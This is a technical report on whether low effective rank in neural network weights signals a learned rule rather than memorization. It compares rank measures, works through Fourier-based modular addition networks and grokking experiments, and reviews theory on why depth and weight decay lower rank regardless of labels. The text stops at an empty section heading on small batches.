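# Low effective rank as a sign of structured solutions in neural networks

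## What effective rank measures and what it is meant to tell apart

Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a matrix makes substantial use of. The idea comes from signal processing. Neural network researchers apply it to the matrices inside a trained network because a low value often accompanies a network that has learned a general rule, while networks that have memorized their training examples tend to show higher values. *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) argues that rank can therefore help when nobody knows what rule to look for. Reading a rule directly out of the weights is slow and, according to the paper, has mostly succeeded on very small networks, whereas finding a matrix's effective rank takes one standard calculation.

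### One task with two kinds of solution

Addition modulo a prime is the usual test case. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 60 and 70 give 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested them on the rest.

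A lookup solution is a setting of the weights that gets the training questions right by storing the answers, and gives no valid rule for unseen inputs. Storing the answers doesn't take many weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For about 3,800 sums, each written as 226 zeros and ones, that is fewer than 8,000 weights. By comparison, two matrices in Nanda and colleagues' transformer have 131,072 weights between them.

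A structured solution is a set of weights that computes the outputs with a compact rule that also works on unseen inputs. For example, the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition learned to place each number at an angle on a few circles and add the angles, which gives the right remainder even for pairs that were not in the training data.

Both solutions score 100 percent on the training questions. Test accuracy separates them when a network holds only one, but a network can hold parts of both. In Nanda and colleagues' runs, the circle mechanism was already in place while test accuracy was still low, because stored answers spoiled the outputs on unseen pairs. Test accuracy jumped only as training removed the stored answers.

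Experimenters can produce a network that has only a lookup solution by shuffling the labels before training. No rule then connects the inputs to the labels, so the network can fit them only by storing each answer. Zhang and colleagues trained the image classifier Inception on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random labels. It still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.78 percent on the test images, about the same as guessing. Random-label networks are the obvious comparison for any proposed sign of structure.

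A weight matrix is a grid of adjustable numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. A network applies several in turn, with simple non-linear steps in between. The embedding table is the weight matrix that gives each input token (in this task, each number from 0 to 112) its own vector. Features are the activations a network computes for a set of inputs, so they depend on both the inputs and the weights. Some papers also call features embeddings, which can be confused with the embedding table.

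Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the error on the training set. Many training recipes add weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) uses a factor of 0.999 for a transformer trained on addition modulo 97. Over 4,000 steps, this decay shrinks the initial random values to 2 percent of their original size.

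Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a network has fitted its training data. Nanda and colleagues' transformers quickly reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, but their test accuracy stayed low before rising to nearly 100 percent after around 10,000 passes through the data. Grokking is useful for studying rank because a single run produces a network that memorizes and later generalizes, with the same architecture and data. The grokking onset is the first step at which test accuracy reaches a stated threshold, which is 95 percent for Mehendale and Chopra and 90 percent for Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*.

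### Four measures of rank

All the measures start from the singular value decomposition. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns it reads

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W v_k = \sigma_k u_k .$$

The vectors v_k (the columns of V) are perpendicular input directions, and the vectors u_k (the columns of U) are perpendicular output directions. The matrix maps a vector along v_k to a vector along u_k and scales its length by σ_k. These scaling factors are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0, and there are min(m, n) of them.

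The exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values. It is not very informative for trained networks, because training hardly ever leaves a singular value at exactly zero. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, note that a tiny perturbation of a matrix can change its rank. One can count only the singular values above a cut-off, but then one has to choose the cut-off.

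Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a measure that needs none. It scales the singular values to sum to one, treats them as a probability distribution and takes the exponential of its Shannon entropy:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Entropy measures how evenly the distribution spreads, and the exponential turns it back into a count of directions. Roy and Vetterli prove that the result lies between 1 and the exact rank. It equals 1 only if exactly one singular value is non-zero, and it equals the exact rank only if all the non-zero singular values are the same. Multiplying the matrix by a non-zero constant doesn't change the effective rank, so weight decay cannot lower it on its own by shrinking all weights by the same factor. The effective rank falls only when training restores some directions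 faster than others.

The stable rank compares the whole matrix with its largest singular value:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

It never exceeds the exact rank, and it varies continuously with the matrix, which is why *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) recommends it for numerical work. The participation ratio also uses squares:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}.$$

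Effective rank follows the general logic that Del Giudice (2020) gives for indices of effective dimensionality, which replace the data with an equivalent number of perpendicular dimensions that all have equal variance.

The measures can differ widely for the same matrix. If a matrix has one singular value of 10 and ninety of 1, they sum to 100, so the scaled values are 0.1 once and 0.01 ninety times. Their entropy is 0.1 × ln 10 + 0.9 × ln 100 ≈ 4.37, and its exponential, the entropy-based effective rank, is about 79. The squared singular values sum to 190, so the stable rank is 190/100 = 1.9 and the participation ratio is 190²/10,090, or about 3.6. For a matrix with ten equal nonzero singular values and no others, all three measures equal 10.

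| Measure | One value of 10, ninety of 1 | Ten equal values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 91 | 10 |
| Effective rank | 79 | 10 |
| Effective rank from squared singular values | 17 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 3.6 | 10 |
| Stable rank | 1.9 | 10 |
| Entropy without the exponential | 4.37 | 2.30 |
| Entropy divided by the exact rank | 0.048 | 0.23 |

All four measures agree on the matrix with ten equal singular values. Compared with that matrix, the uneven one has an effective rank about eight times higher and a stable rank about five times lower. Both results are correct. The stable rank is low because one singular value is much larger than the other ninety, while the effective rank is high because those ninety make up nine tenths of the sum of the singular values. The first five rows of the table stay in the same order for every matrix, because each measure gives more weight to the largest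 singular values than the one above it.

Effective rank and stable rank also diverge in real training runs. Mehendale and Chopra also trained an MLP, a plain network without the transformer's attention mechanism, and tracked its first weight matrix long after the network had generalized. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the matrix's effective rank fell 9 percent, from 114.4 to 104.0. Over the same period, its largest singular value nearly doubled, and the average norms they report imply that its stable rank fell from about 43 to about 24. A reader who saw only the stable rank would conclude that the matrix had lost almost half its directions.

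The two measures also start from different values. Before training, when that 128 by 194 matrix held random numbers, its effective rank was 114.6 out of a possible 128. A random matrix of this shape has a stable rank of only about 40, so a stable rank of 40 after training is not evidence of compression.

### One name for several numbers

Published figures for "effective rank" often come from different formulas. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses the name for the entropy itself, dropping the exponential for convenience. This keeps matrices in the same order but shrinks the differences between them. When effective rank with the exponential halves from 80 to 40, the entropy falls from 4.38 to 3.69, or about 16 percent.

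Yunis and colleagues also omit the exponential and divide the entropy by the rank of the matrix, in order to compare layers with one another and over time. This works for one matrix followed through training, as long as its exact rank stays the same, but it is misleading when comparing layers of different sizes. A matrix of rank 128 with equal singular values scores 0.038 and one of rank 512 scores 0.012, although neither shows any compression.

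Truong keeps the exponential but squares the singular values before scaling them, following earlier work on complexity in grokking. Squaring can reverse a comparison. If the large singular value in the example were 30 instead of 10, the uneven matrix would have an effective rank of 51 without squaring and 2.0 with it, while the even matrix's is 10. Ipsen and Saibaba mention that "effective rank" is also another name for the stable rank. A paper could therefore report the effective rank of the matrix in the table as 79, 17, 4.37 or 1.9, so figures from different papers cannot be compared without knowing the formula each one used.

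### Whose rank it is

Papers also differ in the object they measure. Mehendale and Chopra track individual weight matrices, as do Yunis and colleagues, while Truong tracks the embedding table. Huh and colleagues measure features through the Gram matrix, which records the similarity between the network's features for every pair of test inputs. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) also measures features, using a normalised entropy of the covariance matrix of the last layer before the output. Another option is to measure only the change in the weights since initialisation.

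A result for one of these objects may not hold for another, even within the same network. Truong cites an example from *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025). With weak weight decay, the rank of the embedding table stayed largely stable, while the first layer after it and the product of the two both compressed. Truong's own embedding tables do compress, but Truong does not resolve the disagreement because the two studies differ in task size, architecture and training protocol.

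Matrix multiplication is one reason for such differences. The exact rank of a product of two matrices can never exceed the rank of either factor, and Huh and colleagues use this fact to explain why depth should lower the rank of a purely linear network. Ipsen and Saibaba show that the stable rank does not obey this limit. Suppose that a layer stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves ninety others unchanged, and that the next layer shrinks the stretched direction by a factor of 10 and leaves the others alone. The first layer has a stable rank of 1.9, but the two layers together leave the signal unchanged, so their product has a stable rank of 91. A low stable rank in one layer therefore doesn't show that the computation as a whole is concentrated in a few directions.

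The effective rank of features depends on the inputs as well as the weights. A network can have high-rank weights and low-rank features if the inputs cover only a few of the directions the weights respond to, and the non-linear steps between layers can raise the rank of the features again. The effective rank of the Gram matrix differs from that of the feature matrix only because its singular values are the squares of the feature matrix's. If the feature matrix had the same singular values as the uneven matrix, its effective rank would be 79, and that of its Gram matrix would be 17.

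Random initial weights can make the effective rank of a trained matrix a poor measure of what training changed. Suppose a starting matrix has 91 singular values, all equal to 1, and training adds 9 to one of them. The change has rank 1 by every measure, but the trained matrix, with one singular value of 10 and 90 of 1, has an effective rank of 79. Conversely, Mehendale and Chopra found that as weight decay erased the random start of their transformer, the effective rank of one weight matrix fell to about 60 percent of its initial value, whether or not the network later grokked. Subtracting the initial weights does not solve the problem under such strong decay. Once they have faded from the trained matrix, subtracting them puts them back with the opposite sign, and the difference has a high rank even if everything the network learned fits into a few directions.

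### Two claims to test

Calling low effective rank a reliable sign of a structured solution implies that structured solutions have low effective rank and that other solutions don't. A network that generalizes by a rule but keeps a high effective rank is evidence against the first claim, and a memorizing network with low effective rank is evidence against the second.

Much of the evidence bears only on the claim that structured solutions have low effective rank. A fall in effective rank while a network groks supports that claim, but it doesn't show whether a network that kept memorizing, under the same weight decay and for as many steps, would have ended up with an equally low rank. Testing this requires networks trained on random labels or runs that never generalize. Anyone who infers a rule from low rank in an unfamiliar network is assuming that lookup solutions don't also have low rank.

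Huh and colleagues base that inference on the intuition that a model that fits every training example without finding any structure will generally have a Gram matrix of higher rank on test data than a model with a more economical representation. One known source of exceptions is low-rank bias, the tendency of an architecture or a training method to produce low-rank weights or features. For example, Huh and colleagues found that untrained deep networks with random weights produce features of lower effective rank than untrained shallow ones do.

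Either claim may also be true as a tendency within one architecture but not as a general law. Whether an effective rank counts as "low" depends on the comparison. In a matrix with 128 singular values, an effective rank of 60 is low compared with 115 for an untrained matrix. It may be ordinary compared with a memorizing network after the same number of training steps, and it is high compared with the roughly ten directions that a rule with five circles needs, at two directions per circle.

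## The rank that algorithms for modular addition require

Each circle takes up two directions, so the rank of the embedding table depends on how many circles a network uses. The rule doesn't fix that number. One circle is enough in principle to get every sum right, but some trained networks use about five, and others use nearly all the circles that the modulus allows.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found the procedure, which they call Fourier multiplication, by reverse-engineering a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Each circle has a frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 56 that sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle. The number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. Frequencies above 56 only repeat the same circles in the opposite direction. The transformer used the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

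Let θ_a stand for the angle w_k a and θ_b for the angle w_k b. The embedding table supplies the cosine and sine of both angles for each key frequency. The attention and MLP layers then multiply these values and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the sum:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b + \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b.$$

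The last layer has to give a score to each of the 113 possible answers c. With θ_c for the angle w_k c, it uses the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) = \cos\theta_c\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) + \sin\theta_c\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b).$$

The cosine and sine of θ_c don't depend on the input, so the layer can store them in its weights and only has to compute a weighted sum. The sum is 1 when c is the right remainder and less than 1 for every other answer. The network adds these sums over its key frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

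For example, frequency 14 places 60 at 156 degrees and 70 at 242 degrees. These angles add up to 398 degrees, which is a full turn plus 38 degrees. The remainder when 60 + 70 is divided by 113 is 17, which frequency 14 also places at 38 degrees.

With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer on the circle scores almost as much, 0.9985. Additional frequencies help because an answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others. If the five key frequencies have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59.

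The trained weights follow these formulas closely. At frequency 14, the signal that the last layer uses as the cosine of the sum contains the product of cosines and the product of sines with coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6, close to the equal and opposite values that the identity requires. A weighted sum of the five waves accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any key frequency from the outputs sharply raised the error, but removing any other frequency did not.

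### From frequencies to rank

An embedding table E that contains only these waves has the form

$$E = \sum_{k}\left(c_k u_k^{\top} + s_k v_k^{\top}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the key frequencies. The column c_k lists the 113 values of cos(w_k a), and s_k lists the sines. The vectors u_k and v_k, each with 128 entries, are the directions along which the network represents the two waves. Every term has rank 1, so K frequencies give a rank of at most 2K.

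The columns c_k and s_k are perpendicular and equally long whichever frequencies the network uses, so the rank is 2K as long as the vectors u_k and v_k are linearly independent. If these vectors are also perpendicular and equally long, all 2K nonzero singular values are the same and the effective rank is 2K as well. Five frequencies modulo 113 give a rank of 10. The effective rank is a little lower if the frequencies differ in strength. It falls to 9.5 when two of the five are at half strength.

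The embedding table in Nanda and colleagues' transformer contained a sixth frequency that later layers made little use of, which brings the number of directions in that table to 12. Nanda and colleagues report the rank of about 10 for a different matrix, the one that turns the activations of the 512 neurons into the 113 output scores. Approximating this matrix with the ten cosine and sine directions left an error of under 0.55 percent of its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Such a small error hardly affects the effective rank. If the ten main directions were equally strong and the error were spread evenly over the other 103, the effective rank would still be only about 11.4.

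The prediction of two directions per frequency holds for the embedding table and the output layer, but not for everything in between. Each frequency produces four products of sines and cosines, so five frequencies produce 20. Nanda and colleagues found 20 significant components when they analysed the outputs as waves in a and b. Features in the middle of the network could therefore have a higher rank than the embedding table, even though both are part of the same algorithm.

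*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the transformers Nanda and colleagues analysed had between three and eight frequencies, which corresponds to ranks between 6 and 16. It also notes that one-layer MLPs in other work learned about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which means all 56 for a modulus of 113.

### The same rule at nearly full rank

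The algorithm can use more than five frequencies. If a network uses all 56 at equal strength, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. The embedding table then has rank 112 out of a possible 113, missing only the direction that gives every number the same value. Yet the network still adds angles on circles, and its rule is as valid for unseen pairs as the five-frequency version.

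Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for a complete network of this kind. It has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input. Every neuron j has a frequency w_j and three phases, which shift its waves along the circle. Leaving out constant factors, the score for answer c is

$$f_c(a,b) = \sum_{j}\cos(w_j c + \gamma_j)\,\big[\cos(w_j a + \alpha_j) + \cos(w_j b + \beta_j)\big]^2, \qquad \alpha_j + \beta_j = \gamma_j .$$

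Squaring the sum of two cosines produces waves in a + b, a − b, 2a and 2b, plus a constant. Multiplying by the cosine for c turns the wave in a + b into one half of cos(w_j(a+b−c)), plus a wave in a + b + c. The condition on the phases cancels the phase of the a + b − c term, so this term peaks at the right answer for every neuron. The phases of all the other terms vary randomly between neurons, so these terms largely cancel when there are many neurons. The remaining sum of cosines over all frequencies is large for the right remainder and close to zero for the rest.

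The first layer of this network needs twice as many directions per frequency as a shared embedding table does. A transformer looks up a and b in the same table, so each frequency needs only one cosine column and one sine column for both numbers. Gromov's network receives a string of 226 zeros and ones, where a single 1 in the first half marks a and a single 1 in the second half marks b. The two halves have separate weights, and a wave over the first half is perpendicular to the same wave over the second. Each frequency can therefore use four directions, a cosine and a sine for each number. With 56 frequencies and enough neurons, the layer uses 224 of the 226 possible directions. Because the phases are random, these directions become almost equally strong in a very wide network, so the effective rank is also close to 224.

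Gromov also found that training leads to nearly the same weights as the formula. Trained networks developed periodic weights at the predicted frequencies, and the difference between γ and α + β clustered around zero, more tightly with the optimizer AdamW than with plain gradient descent. The networks reached perfect test accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training can find phases that cancel better than random ones. This happened under plain gradient descent, with no weight decay or other regularization. Some noise remained in the final weights, which were slightly less periodic than the exact solution.

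*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why training might lead to networks that use every frequency. A network's margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer, at the input pair where this gap is smallest. Scaling up the weights would increase the margin without limit, so the paper compares networks whose weights have the same norm. It builds on an earlier theorem about networks trained with a penalty on the norm. As that penalty approaches zero, the margin of the best possible weights approaches the largest that their norm permits.

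For a one-hidden-layer network with squaring neurons, Morwani and colleagues work out exactly what a maximum-margin solution to modular addition looks like. Each active neuron responds to a single frequency, its phases satisfy the same condition as in Gromov's formula, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron, where p is the modulus. The largest margin is

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\;\frac{1}{p^{1/2}(p-1)} .$$

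The scores above help explain why all frequencies appear. The paper measures weights with a norm that adds up the cubes of the neurons' lengths. A squaring neuron's output also grows with the cube of its length, so fixing the norm fixes the total strength the network can divide among its waves. Putting all this strength into one frequency gives a margin of 0.0015 per unit of strength. Dividing it equally among the five key frequencies gives 0.48, and dividing it equally among all 56 gives 1.01, the most any division can achieve.

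The result also determines the rank of the first layer. In a maximum-margin network, the unwanted waves must cancel exactly, which requires the neurons at each frequency to cover all four of its directions. The first layer of every such network modulo 113 therefore has rank 224 out of 226. Large margins at a small weight norm and low rank are two ways of defining "simple", but for this network they favour opposite solutions.

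The theorem applies only to networks that have at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for a modulus of 113, and that train on all pairs, so there are no unseen inputs. The norm also matters. Ordinary weight decay penalizes squared weights, so doubling a neuron's length multiplies its contribution by eight but its penalty by only four, which may favour fewer, larger neurons. In Morwani and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with the cubic norm approached the predicted margin and used every frequency. Networks with a squared penalty and the more common ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero) came close to one frequency per neuron, with typically about 90 percent of a neuron's power at its strongest frequency.

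A network can get every sum right without taking Fourier form. Morwani and colleagues construct weights for the same squaring network that fit all the pairs but aren't concentrated on particular frequencies. Those weights have a smaller margin, which the paper gives as the reason training doesn't arrive at them.

### Two trained networks that add modulo 97

Mehendale and Chopra trained a transformer and an MLP on addition modulo 97, where 48 frequencies are available. The transformer uses Nanda and colleagues' design, which has one layer with four attention heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 512 neurons. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input and is trained with cross-entropy, a loss that is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. The MLP follows Gromov's design, with 128 squaring neurons that take two one-hot inputs of length 97. It is trained with mean squared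 error, which penalizes any difference between the outputs and a target of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96.

Both networks train with AdamW on all their training pairs at once. Of 30 transformers with different random starting weights, 29 generalized, as did all 15 MLPs.

| | Transformer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that read the numbers | One table for both a and b | Separate weights for a and b |
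| Loss | Cross-entropy | Mean squared error |
| Weight decay setting | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Pairs in the training set | 2,822 of 9,409 | 3,293 of 9,409 |
| Training steps | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Frequencies with 90 percent of the power | 4.2 of 48 | 33.7 of 48 |
| Directions per frequency | 2 | 4 |
| Directions that these frequencies call for | 8.4 | 134.8 |

The frequency counts come from the transformer's embedding table and the MLP's first weight matrix, and power is the squared strength of each wave in those weights. Mehendale and Chopra also report that 45.2 of the MLP's 48 frequencies hold 99 percent of the power, a stricter cut-off. That figure isn't directly comparable with the transformer's 4.2, but the 90 percent counts still differ by a factor of eight.

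The prediction of 8.4 directions fits the transformer well. On average, it takes the 8.8 strongest singular directions of the embedding table to reach 95 percent of the sum of its squared singular values, and truncating the table to about eight directions leaves test accuracy almost unchanged. The table also has a tail of weak directions that raises its effective rank, and reaching 99 percent takes about 30 directions.

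The MLP's frequencies require about 135 directions, but its first weight matrix has only 128 rows, so its rank is at most 128. The layer has too few neurons to give every frequency its full four directions, and a solution spread across this many frequencies cannot have low rank. At step 15,000, when test accuracy had already reached 100 percent, the effective rank was 115.6, slightly higher than before training. It later fell to 104.0, which is still 81 percent of the maximum.

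These MLPs had learned a structured solution. They gave the right answer for the 6,116 pairs that were not in the training set, and their neurons had become periodic. Mehendale and Chopra measure periodicity with a score that is 0.5 for a neuron with a single frequency and about 0.02 to 0.03 for one with no structure, and the MLPs averaged 0.457. Yet their effective rank at step 15,000 was not enough to distinguish them from untrained networks. The claim that structured solutions have low effective rank therefore fails for these MLPs, even though modular addition supplies its best-known example.

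Part of the difference between the two architectures comes from the loss. A target with a single 1 among 97 outputs contains every frequency in equal measure, so if an MLP that matches its targets loses one frequency, its outputs are off by about 14 percent. Cross-entropy only requires the right answer to score higher than the others, which a few frequencies can achieve. But MLPs trained with cross-entropy still ended with effective ranks of 102 or 71, depending on the learning rate, far above the transformer's eight or so directions. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the remaining gap to the architecture, because the input that attention passes to the transformer's neurons already lies in a few directions.

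Other changes to the MLP changed its final effective rank, but it still generalized. With mean squared error, the rank was 81 for ReLU neurons and 79 for neurons with GELU, a smoother activation. Stronger weight decay raised it to 117 because it limited the growth of the largest singular values. MLPs that learned multiplication modulo 97 ended at 102, and those that learned addition modulo 113 ended at 110. One type of network can thus solve this kind of task with an effective rank from about 71 to 117 out of 128.

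### What the singular values leave out

Even when a structured solution has low rank, its singular values describe only part of it. Two calculations made for this report show how much they leave out.

Suppose that someone shuffles the rows of the transformer's embedding table, so that each number receives another number's vector, and leaves the other weights alone. Shuffling the rows multiplies the table by a permutation matrix P. If the table is UΣV^⊤, the shuffled table is

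$$PE = (PU)\,\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of PU are still perpendicular and of length 1, so this is a valid singular value decomposition with the same singular values. The exact rank, effective rank, stable rank and participation ratio therefore stay the same. But the network now adds the wrong numbers. For a random shuffle, it gets about one sum in 113 right, which is no better than guessing.

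The shuffled network still computes a regular function, the sum of a and b after a fixed recoding of both numbers. Gromov gives closed-form weights for a family of such tasks, in which the network applies an arbitrary function to each input and then adds the results. When these functions are permutations, the first layer is the one for ordinary addition with its columns in a different order. A random permutation of 113 numbers takes about 612 bits to write down. The network would have to memorize it in addition to the rule for adding angles, yet any measure based on singular values would be the same as for ordinary addition.

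This insensitivity to order can also be useful, because rank can reveal that a table is compact before anyone has found the right order for its rows, although it doesn't help find that order. For example, every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. A table for multiplication can therefore be a table of circles when its rows are ordered by exponent. Its waves are hard to see in the usual order, but its rank is the same in both. Fourier measures do depend on the order. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure of how few frequencies dominate worked well for following grokking in addition, but that multiplication needed a different measure.

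The second calculation concerns how much information low rank leaves open. Knowing that the embedding table modulo 113 has rank 10 means knowing that its columns lie in some 10-dimensional subspace of a 113-dimensional space. Specifying which one takes

$$10 \times (113 - 10) = 1{,}030$$

real numbers. A network that uses the Fourier algorithm has far less choice, because its subspace consists of the cosines and sines of five frequencies out of 56. There are 3,819,816 ways to choose them, so naming the choice takes about 22 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store one weight.

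Low rank accounts for a large share of the table's compactness. An unrestricted table of 113 by 128 has 14,464 free numbers, while a table of rank 10 has 2,310. Of these, 1,280 set the directions in which the network represents its ten waves, and later layers can adapt to almost any choice of directions. The other 1,030 set how the 113 input numbers lie relative to one another, which determines whether addition works. The Fourier rule replaces these 1,030 numbers with 22 bits. Low rank alone leaves them all free, so it also allows many arrangements that have nothing to do with addition.

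Comparing tables by the number of bits needed to describe them can reverse their order by rank. A table with all 56 frequencies at equal strength has a rank of 112, but specifying which frequencies it uses takes no bits because it uses all of them.

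## Why training lowers rank whatever the labels

Depth, weight decay and small batches can each lower a network's rank. Most of the theorems that explain why make no assumption about whether the labels follow a rule, so they also apply to networks trained on random labels. The low rank they predict is therefore not evidence of a structured solution.

### Random networks lose rank with depth

The low-rank bias that Huh and colleagues found in untrained networks cannot come from the labels. They drew 4,096 samples of random weights for networks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, each layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs. They passed 256 random inputs through the networks and measured the effective rank of the features' Gram matrix. The effective rank fell as depth increased, both with and without ReLU activations and for both normally and uniformly distributed weights.

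In the purely linear networks, this happens because the singular values spread apart, not because the exact rank falls. A random square matrix has full rank with probability 1, and so does a product of several. If 16 layers all stretched one direction twice as much as another, the first would end up stretched 65,536 times as much as the second. Random layers don't align this exactly, but the gaps between singular values still widen as layers are added.

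Huh and colleagues conjecture that a larger share of the possible weight settings produces low-rank features in deeper networks, which makes training more likely to end at one of those settings. Their experiments support this explanation but do not prove it. They point out that random sampling may never produce the kinds of weights that gradient descent finds, so they also trained the networks to zero error on regression tasks of known rank. Training moved the rank of the features towards the rank of the task, but deeper networks still ended up with lower effective ranks than shallow ones. Networks with 4 or 8 layers did best on held-out data, so the networks with the lowest rank did not generalize best.

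The bias can also prevent a network from fitting its training data. When the same researchers trained ReLU networks on linear functions of rank 1 to 64, the final training loss rose with both the depth of the network and the rank of the function. However, a network with a strong low-rank bias may still be able to memorize random class labels. With ten classes, the label matrix has rank at most 10, and shuffling the labels only reorders its columns, which leaves its singular values unchanged.

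### Weight decay on multiplied matrices

Weight decay favors low rank when a network multiplies two matrices directly, with no non-linear step between them. It doesn't favor low rank in a single matrix, because it penalizes the sum of the squared singular values, so one singular value of 2 adds the same penalty as four singular values of 1.

Suppose the network computes W = AB, and the penalty is the sum of the squared entries of A and B. Many pairs of factors give the same W. To find the cheapest, write W = UΣV^⊤, and let ‖·‖_F stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Then

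$$\sum_k \sigma_k = \mathrm{tr}(U^{\top}AB\,V) \le \|U^{\top}A\|_F\,\|BV\|_F \le \|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F \le \tfrac12\big(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\big).$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because projecting a matrix cannot increase its norm, and the third because a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. Choosing A = UΣ^{1/2} and B = Σ^{1/2}V^⊤ makes all three equalities. The lowest possible penalty is therefore twice the nuclear norm of W, so weight decay on the factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

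Transformer attention layers multiply matrices in this way. The key and query matrices form one product, and the value and projection matrices form another. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald) studies the effect of weight decay on these products. The derivation assumes that the penalty is part of the loss. AdamW applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradients, so the equivalence is only approximate for the grokking runs that use AdamW.

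The labels play no part in the derivation. To see what the penalty does to pure noise, take a linear network with one-hot inputs and a 100 by 100 matrix Y of random targets, each 1 or −1. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|AB-Y\|_F^2+\lambda\big(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\big).$$

The best AB keeps the singular directions of Y, subtracts 2λ from each singular value and sets any that would become negative to zero. The largest singular value of such a random matrix is about 20. With λ = 5, all singular values below 10 become zero, which reduces the rank by more than half, to about 39, even though the targets contain no rule. The network no longer matches the targets exactly.

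More layers strengthen the preference. For a linear network that multiplies L matrices, Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, give the lowest penalty as

$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=W}\;\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_F^2 \;=\; L\sum_k \sigma_k^{2/L}.$$

The penalty is smallest when the stretching is split evenly across layers, so that each layer contributes a factor of σ_k^{1/L}. The sum on the right is the Schatten quasi-norm with exponent 2/L, raised to the power 2/L. With L = 2 it is the nuclear norm. As L grows, each nonzero term approaches 1 and the sum approaches the exact rank. A matrix with four nonzero singular values, all equal to 1, has a penalty of 4 per layer for any L. A matrix with a single nonzero singular value of 2 has a penalty per layer of 2 when L = 2, 1.41 when L = 4 and 1.15 when L = 10.

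### Jumps from high rank to low rank

With more than two layers, the penalty creates local minima of different ranks, and ordinary gradient descent can settle in one with a higher rank than the data require. Wang and Jacot study matrix completion, in which a deep linear network is trained on some entries of a matrix and has to predict the rest. They prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here uses one randomly chosen entry at each step, can jump from such a minimum to a lower rank but cannot jump back.

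A single direction with strength s in each of L layers illustrates why the jumps go only one way. Its strength in the product is s^L, so the data can change any one layer only in proportion to s^{L−1}, while weight decay shrinks that layer in proportion to s. With three or more layers, decay is stronger once s is small enough, so a direction that has almost disappeared cannot recover. With two layers, both effects are proportional to s, so a large enough error can still bring the direction back.

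Rank can jump down when training draws entries from the same few columns many times in a row, while decay shrinks the columns that receive no updates. The theorem guarantees only a tiny probability for such a run. For a 2 by 2 matrix, with the learning rate of 0.2 and penalty of 0.1 used in one experiment, decay needs roughly 50 steps, so the guaranteed probability is about 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in 10¹⁴. That experiment's network jumped to rank 1 after around 2,000 steps, so jumps can be far more common than the theorem guarantees. In another experiment, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

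In the 2 by 2 experiment, the jump let the network fill in the missing entry correctly because the task had a rank-1 answer. Wang and Jacot note that with enough steps the rank collapses to 1, which is generally below the true rank. The theorem doesn't require the known entries to come from a low-rank matrix, so random entries would not prevent this collapse. But the wait can be extremely long, and the proof covers only linear networks trained by drawing each entry independently, whereas most training goes through the whole dataset before repeating an example.

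### Small batches and the loss of old updates

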